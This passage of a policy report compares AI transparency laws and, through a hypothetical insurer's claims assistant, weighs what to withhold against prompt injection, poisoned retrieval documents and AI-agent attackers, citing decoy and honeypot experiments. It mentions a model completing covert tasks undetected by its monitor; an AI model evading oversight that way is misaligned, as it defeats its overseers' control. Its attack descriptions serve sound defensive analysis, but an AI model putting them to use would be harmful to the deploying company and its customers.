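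US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. Executive Order 13960, issued in 2020, limited the inventories to "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to continue them, but excused the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing individual uses. The inventories mainly describe what each system is for, so they are more useful to an attacker for choosing a target than for planning an attack.

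### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who must disclose | What the public gets | What customers or regulators get | Grounds for withholding from the public | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers; public bodies that use the systems | Database entry with instructions for use | Technical documentation for authorities; instructions for deployers | Restricted entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control | Main rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
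| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers | Summary of training content | Technical documentation for authorities; a guide for companies building on the model | None stated for the summary; the Code of Practice protects safety and security measures in other documents | In force; some older models have until August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Model report; safety framework from large developers | Risk assessments and incident reports for the state | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | In force |
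| California AB 2013 | Developers of public generative AI | Summary of training data | Nothing further | Exempts some security and defence systems entirely | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Model report; safety framework from large developers | Incident reports for the state | Similar to SB 53 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| US federal inventories | Federal agencies | List of AI uses | Reports to the White House budget office | Classified or sensitive uses | In operation |
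| UK ATRS | Central government bodies | Record of each tool in scope | Nothing further | Freedom of information exemptions, including security and gaming | Mandatory as policy, not statute |

### Which parts of a model card the law requires

These laws require private companies to publish some, but not all, of the fields that commonly appear in a model card. The next table leaves out the two government schemes.

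| Field | Who must publish it | Who else must receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | EU providers that modify another general-purpose model, in the training summary | Providers of high-risk systems, through contracts with suppliers |
| Architecture | No one, unless an open-source developer wants the EU exemption | EU regulators on request; companies building on a general-purpose model |
| Training data | EU general-purpose model providers; developers under AB 2013 | EU regulators, in more detail |
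| Preprocessing | Developers under AB 2013, in general terms | EU regulators |
| Intended uses | EU high-risk providers; frontier developers in California and New York | Customers in the EU |
| Error rates by subgroup | EU high-risk providers, where appropriate | Deployers |
| Decision thresholds | No one expressly | EU regulators, if needed to show that a high-risk system complies |
| Known limitations | EU high-risk providers | Companies building on a general-purpose model |
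| Safety filters | Large frontier developers, as part of a general account of how they reduce catastrophic risks | The AI Office, from signatories of the Code of Practice |
| System prompt, tools and retrieval sources | No one expressly | EU regulators, if needed to assess a high-risk system |

These laws therefore conflict with the security measure only narrowly, most clearly over the names of training datasets and the weaknesses that EU providers will have to describe in public instructions for high-risk systems. In both cases the law requires companies to disclose information that can help an attacker, and most of them have no explicit security ground for withholding it, though they can still choose how specific to be.

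Companies have much more freedom to withhold the facts that matter most for prompt injection. None of these laws expressly requires a private company to publish its chatbot's system prompt, the list of tools the chatbot can use, or the documents it searches. A company that publishes them does so by choice or because customers need them.

Frontier developers also publish much more than the law requires. SB 53 requires summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, but it doesn't require developers to report how often a model completed a covert task without its monitor detecting it, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1. A developer could probably cut most of a 200-page system card and still comply. Much of what outsiders know about these models comes from voluntary disclosure, which a company could withdraw without having to invoke a security exemption.

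### Who checks a redaction

A company that removes information for security reasons may also be hiding a fault or protecting its market position. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), companies can obstruct the AI Act's transparency duties by claiming that basic functions of a system are trade secrets. These other motives are harder to detect under a law that accepts both commercial and security reasons, as SB 53 does, because the same sentence may qualify for removal on both grounds.

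In California, developers decide what to redact and don't need an agency's approval before publication. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers, and the five-year rule preserves the evidence for such a case. The law also protects certain employees who report violations, and they may be the only people who know that a security justification is false. The public has only the developer's explanation, which can be vague if more detail would reveal what the redaction protects.

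New York could come to check redactions more closely. The RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the office can adopt rules to implement the law. Those rules might, for example, define what counts as an adequate reason for a redaction. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* says the office and the state's Attorney General will each enforce some of large developers' duties.

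European regulators can better judge what a company has left out, because they can obtain the fuller documents and compare them with the public ones. The Omnibus gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems whose developer also makes the underlying model, such as a company's own chatbot. The AI Office can order the company to provide access and explanations and to preserve documents. If the company refuses, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover. Anyone can complain to the authorities about a suspected breach. But the regulator must also protect confidential information, so the public may learn only that it reached a decision and the main reasons for it.

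The UK's policy gives outsiders the clearest way to challenge a redaction. Someone who doubts an "EXEMPT" entry can make a freedom of information request for the missing details. If the department refuses, the requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator who can read the withheld material and order its release. For many exemptions, including the one for defence, the department must also show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The process takes time and covers only public bodies.

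Developers sometimes accept outside checks that no statute requires. Anthropic, for example, let METR disclose whether the company had redacted its second review. A reader who doubts a redaction in a document published under SB 53 has no such assurance and no right of appeal. They can complain to the Attorney General, who doesn't have to act.

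## Choosing what to withhold: measures for developers and deployers

Where the law allows a choice, an organisation has to decide item by item what to withhold. For example, a hypothetical insurer runs a claims assistant on an open-weight language model, whose parameters anyone can download. The insurer has fine-tuned the model on past claims. The assistant searches a store of policy documents and repair estimates, to which garages upload their own files. Its three tools let it look up a policy, ask a customer for a document and approve a small payment. Customers send claims through a phone app containing a second, much smaller model that checks whether photos of the damage are clear enough.

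### A rule for each item

The insurer should withhold an item when:

(1 − r) × Δp × L > B

All the terms refer to the same period, such as a year:

- r is the chance that an attacker learns the item anyway
- Δp is how much knowing the item raises the chance of a successful attack, including by making the attacker more likely to choose this target
- L is the loss from a successful attack, including losses to customers and other outsiders
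- B is the value of publication to others, such as customers, researchers and regulators

The left-hand side is the expected loss that withholding prevents. Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability p without the item and p + Δp with it. If the insurer withholds the item, the attacker still gets it with probability r, so the attack succeeds with probability p + rΔp rather than the p + Δp that would follow from publishing. Withholding therefore lowers the probability of success by (1 − r) × Δp, and multiplying this by L gives the expected loss prevented, in money.

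The numbers are usually rough. A company may go years without a successful attack, so its own records are of little help in estimating Δp, and the laboratory experiments described earlier gave very different results for different systems and attacks. The value of r rises as attackers get better tools, and B is spread over many people the company never meets.

The break-even value of Δp is often easier to work out than Δp itself. If r is 0.5, L is £200,000 and B is £1,000, withholding is worthwhile only if Δp is above one percentage point. The insurer's staff may not know whether Δp is three points or six, but still agree that it is more than one.

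The insurer also has a reason to underestimate B, because most of the benefit of publication goes to other people. Someone outside the security team, such as the manager who handles customer complaints, should estimate B. If several facts help an attacker mainly in combination, the insurer should apply the rule to the whole set as well as to each fact.

### Estimating what an attacker can learn

The insurer can estimate r by looking for the information itself. It could give the task to someone who has never worked on the assistant, with only the company's name and an AI agent to help. That person would:

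- read the company's papers, blog posts, staff profiles and job advertisements, including old copies in web archives
- search code-sharing sites and model libraries for the names of the company and its engineers
- look up the company's servers in an index such as Censys
- unpack the current phone app and earlier versions of it
- open an ordinary customer account, ask the assistant about itself and run a fingerprinting tool on its answers

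The searcher should record where they found each item and how long it took. If it took ten minutes, r is close to 1. Failing to find an item is weaker evidence, because an attacker may have more time or know a former employee.

Companies sell external attack surface management products, which carry out part of this search continuously. *Active Cyber Defence 2 ASM experiment* describes six months of experiments in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre ran commercial trials of these products. They look mainly for internet-facing systems, so someone still has to read the papers and unpack the app.

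For a more structured estimate of what an attacker knows, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, provide a questionnaire of 33 questions. People who know the system but not the attacks can fill it in, each time with one kind of attacker in mind, such as a customer or an employee. Three questions deal directly with the attacker's knowledge:

- how easily the attacker can learn exactly which data trained the model
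- how easily the attacker can find or create a similar dataset
- how much the attacker knows about the model's design, training and deployment

FRAME converts the answers about security into scores between 0 and 1. For each attack on its list, it multiplies the scores for the conditions that the attack requires and rescales the result to get the attack's feasibility. Then it calculates:

likelihood = feasibility × success rate in published research

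risk = 10 × likelihood × impact, up to a maximum of 10

The insurer could answer the questionnaire twice, once as if it had published an item and once as if it had not. A large change in the risk score would suggest that the item matters. However, the change does not measure Δp, because FRAME rescales feasibility relative to the other attacks on its list. A score of zero for any required condition also reduces the attack's risk to zero, so an owner who is too confident about secrecy could make a serious attack disappear from the ranking.

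Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems, including one that ranks product reviews on a shopping site. The second-highest risk for that system was an attack prepared on a proxy model that the attacker had trained on public reviews. The site can't hide those reviews because they are meant for shoppers to read. The insurer has a similar problem with its photo checker, because pictures of damaged cars are easy to collect even if it keeps its own claims private.

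Three experts gave FRAME's rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy, but they had seen the rankings before judging them, and the evaluation did not compare the rankings with real attacks. The questionnaire has no questions about system prompts, agent tools or retrieval sources, so the insurer would have to add its own.

### What staff publish

Staff can't protect technical details if nobody tells them which ones are sensitive. OWASP counts model and experiment documentation among an organisation's AI assets, along with text that the system automatically adds to a model's input, such as a system prompt. The insurer could label each item as public, for partners or internal, and give it an owner and a review date. An engineer would then know not to paste the assistant's tool list into a public help forum. The main drawback is the staff time this takes. Labelling fails if the insurer marks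 almost everything internal, because people start ignoring the labels.

Before the insurer releases a paper, blog post or job advertisement, a reviewer can compare it with a list of the facts that are already public, looking for sentences that seem harmless alone but would help an attacker when combined with those facts. Review delays publication, and researchers who can't publish may leave. The reviewer also won't see everything that gets published, such as an employee's online profile or a software supplier's advertisement that names the insurer as a customer. The insurer can use its contracts to limit what suppliers disclose, but has much less control over what former employees write.

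If the insurer wants to publish a research model, it can keep it distinct from the production model. Attacks often transfer between similar models, so changing the name or retraining on the same data is not enough. The insurer could train the research model on public photos and use different inputs in production. This requires a second training run, but outsiders who test the research model learn less about the system that decides real claims.

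Publishing a detailed description of a model can defeat the purpose of withholding the model itself. MITRE notes that researchers replicated GPT-2 from public documentation while OpenAI was still withholding the full model.

### Apps, servers and agent tools

The insurer can add an automatic check that stops an app release if the package contains revealing model names, developers' notes or the addresses of test servers. This keeps attackers from finding these details with the simplest searches of the package. Removing the details makes faults slightly harder to diagnose, and the developers have to keep any notices that open-source licences require. The check does little against an attacker who examines the model file, and it can't remove details from older versions that remain on phones and download sites.

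MITRE suggests the stronger measure of running both the model and its preprocessing in the cloud. Attackers then have no model file to extract and can't study the preprocessing. However, the operator has to pay for servers, the feature stops working offline, and users' data leaves the phone. The last drawback is small for the insurer, because customers send it their photos anyway.

The insurer should require a login for the server pages that list models and software versions. It can keep one public health check that returns only whether the service is working. This prevents strangers from taking an inventory and takes little work, although the insurer's monitoring software will need credentials. Forgotten servers and error messages can still reveal the same facts.

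In a laboratory test reported in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), an AI agent attacked an imitation records service whose debugging page exposed a working access key. The agent stole the records in all 20 attempts when the page was open and in none of 20 after Ghifiardi closed it. The agent ran on a small model and knew in advance where to look. Because a key gives direct access, the test provides little evidence on whether hiding a version number would hinder an attacker.

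The insurer can apply the same approach to the assistant's tool definitions, showing them only after login and only to people whose role requires them. A garage would see the upload function, which its software needs, but not the payment tool. This mainly disadvantages outside developers, who can't judge whether a connection is worth building until they have an account.

A login gives little protection if anyone can create an account. MITRE records a case in which the facial recognition company Clearview AI kept its code behind a password, but a configuration error let any visitor register. An outside researcher found production credentials and keys to storage that held 70,000 video samples. An insurer's AI assistant may also describe its tools to a customer who asks. The insurer therefore needs to check permissions every time the assistant tries to use a tool, so that an injected instruction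 can't trigger a payment the user has no right to make.

### Different detail for different readers

Tiered disclosure makes withholding an item from the public less harmful, because the people who most need it can still get it. When the insurer applies the rule, B should include only the item's value to people who would not get it through tiered disclosure.

The insurer's public page could explain what the assistant does and where it performs badly. Garages would get instructions on how the assistant handles their uploads. Researchers who sign an agreement could test the assistant and see detailed error rates, and the regulator could see anything it needs. The insurer would have to vet the researchers and keep all the versions of this information consistent.

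The chance of a leak depends heavily on the size of the group. Suppose each recipient has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking a document in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is:

20 researchers: 1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2 per cent

2,000 garages: 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 per cent

The insurer should therefore treat anything it sends to all its garages as nearly public. Some of the garages may also be attackers themselves, such as one that inflates its estimates.

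### Decoys

An organisation can also plant false information to catch people who are looking for real information. OWASP suggests fake data servers with names like "lab", and apparently misplaced documents that lead to a honeypot. The insurer could leave a document in an unlisted web folder giving the address of a claims server that has no real function. Honest customers would have no reason to connect to that server, so a connection would alert the insurer to reconnaissance it otherwise couldn't see. MITRE's catalogue lists 37 mitigations, none of which is a decoy.

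The evidence that decoys hinder human attackers is fairly strong. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes an experiment with more than 130 professional security testers. Some attacked a network of 50 real machines, and others the same network with 50 decoys added. With decoys present, successes with the most popular exploit fell by 65 per cent, and every participant set off a decoy alert before exploiting a real machine. The participants had little time and faced no live defenders, so they may have been less careful than real attackers.

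Decoys worked best on participants who knew that the network might contain deception, and who attacked twice as many decoys as those who hadn't been warned. In an earlier study, Ferguson-Walter's team told three testers that a network had decoys when it had none, and the testers spent much of their time looking for them. Disclosing that decoys exist may therefore help the defender, although 90 per cent of organisations would rather not, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. Publishing how the decoys work is riskier. When the three testers received the decoy system's user guide, they avoided detection, though only by using slower methods.

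How well decoys work against AI attackers depends on where they are placed. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in 2 of 10 attempts without decoys. With each of three decoy arrangements, it stole none in 10 attempts. About 90 per cent of its commands went to the decoys, but there were too few attempts to show that the decoys prevented thefts.

Ghifiardi found that an agent ignored decoys placed beside a real leak. When a fake key replaced the leaked one, the service detected and cut off the agent in 19 of 20 attempts. Closing the leak had already stopped all thefts, so the fake key prevented no additional ones.

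In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used decoys to protect web applications that still had exploitable flaws. An AI model read each application's code and planned fake pages and credentials. Anyone who used a decoy, or sent an attack to a place the model had marked as risky, was moved to an isolated copy of the application.

| Attacker and applications | Real systems compromised without decoys | With decoys and the isolated copy |
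|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 applications used in designing the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 applications | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new applications | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX is an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions. In about half of its runs against the defended systems, its exploit worked on the copy instead of the real system. Planning the decoys typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes, though the operator also has to run the copy. The defence can fail if an exploit arrives before the system has identified the attacker, and an attacker who changes identity is treated as a new visitor.

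Decoys can also catch legitimate users. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, an AI agent that already had the correct key used a fake one it found instead, and lost its access. A temporary block is therefore safer than a permanent one. Attackers are also adapting. *Rouxii* (2026) describes tests of AI attackers given signs for recognising honeypots and techniques for sabotaging them. The insurer should never put false information in a model card or customer guide, because honest readers would rely on it.

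### Eight decisions for the claims assistant

All the figures in this table are invented. The fifth column is (1 − r) × Δp × L, the expected yearly loss that withholding would prevent.

| Item | r | Δp (percentage points) | L | Loss prevented | B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the base language model | 0.9 | 1 | £200,000 | £200 | £5,000 | Publish |
| Version of the server software | 0.3 | 3 | £1,000,000 | £21,000 | £500 | Withhold |
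| The fact that the assistant reads garages' estimates | 0.8 | 5 | £200,000 | £2,000 | £6,000 | Publish |
| How the assistant selects documents | 0.2 | 4 | £200,000 | £6,400 | £500 | Withhold |
| Tool definitions | 0.5 | 2 | £200,000 | £2,000 | £1,500 | Show after login |
| Exact limit for automatic payments | 0.4 | 10 | £150,000 | £9,000 | £2,000 | Withhold |
| Name of the photo-checking model | 0.95 | 5 | £50,000 | £125 | £1,000 | Publish |
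| Accuracy by type of claim | 0.3 | 2 | £150,000 | £2,100 | £15,000 | Publish |

An attacker can probably identify an assistant's base model with a few ordinary questions. Customers and researchers need the model's name to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects the assistant.

A flaw in the server software could expose every customer's claim, so the possible loss is much larger. Outsiders have little use for the software's version number, and the insurer's engineers can still see it after logging in.

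**Garages' estimates.** Garages already know that they upload estimates, and customers have a privacy interest in knowing what the assistant reads. Preventing text in an estimate from triggering a payment is a better protection against injected instructions than hiding the fact that the assistant reads estimates.

**Document selection.** An attacker who knows which phrases make the assistant select a document can put those phrases in a false estimate. Garages don't need this information to submit estimates.

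Whether to withhold tool definitions is a close decision. If r were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the loss prevented by withholding them would fall to £1,200, less than the value of publishing them. Showing the definitions only after login avoids having to settle the exact value of r, because the developers who need them can still get them.

If an insurer's software can approve claims of up to £400, a fraudster who knows the limit will claim £390. Fraudsters could look for the limit by submitting claims of different sizes, but each attempt would leave a record. The insurer can tell customers that software approves some small claims without disclosing the limit, and can change the limit if it leaks.

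**Photo-checking model.** The app reveals the model's identity, and an attacker who fools the model only gets a blurred photo accepted. If the insurer later used the model to detect faked damage, L would rise sharply. The insurer should then move the model to a server, since hiding the model's name would still achieve little.

**Accuracy.** Customers who know that an insurer's AI assistant often misjudges flood claims can ask for a human to decide theirs. A fraudster could use the same fact, so the insurer should publish accuracy only for broad categories of claims and have staff check claims in the categories where the assistant is least accurate.

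### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can't hide the model's parameters, architecture or tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Anyone can test attacks on a downloaded copy without a rate limit or monitoring, and the developer can't recall the copies. The developer can still withhold details of the training data, unreleased versions and the monitoring on any service it runs.

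A company that deploys a downloadable model, such as an insurer, can still withhold its fine-tuned parameters, system prompt, tool definitions, document store and payment limit, because none of these come with the download. Hiding which base model it uses is much harder.

According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users noticed references to Kimi in a new model from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software. Cursor then confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to produce the finished model, so even extensive further training had not concealed its origin.

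Removing the name would not have been enough to hide the base model. BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that Moonshot's staff tested the tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's. Replacing a base model's tokenizer means retraining the model to work with different tokens, so developers have good reason to keep it. BestHub also reports that Kimi's licence requires large commercial products to display the model's name, so a deployer should read a base model's licence before deciding whether to keep the model secret.

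### Whether withholding reduces attacks

Ghifiardi's experiment shows that closing a leak can stop an attack when the leak provides a key. The evidence for withholding model names, version numbers and tool lists is only indirect, because the experiments on attackers' knowledge measure how much a fact helps someone already attacking a particular system, not whether organisations that withhold it suffer fewer successful attacks.

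A honeypot operator could test this more directly by setting up 200 identical decoy servers, hiding the version numbers on a random half, and counting how many in each group attackers break into over several months. The servers would need to be isolated and have a real flaw for attackers to exploit, since counting visits would mostly measure scanning. The same design would work for tool lists, with decoy agents that show their tools either to everyone or only after login.
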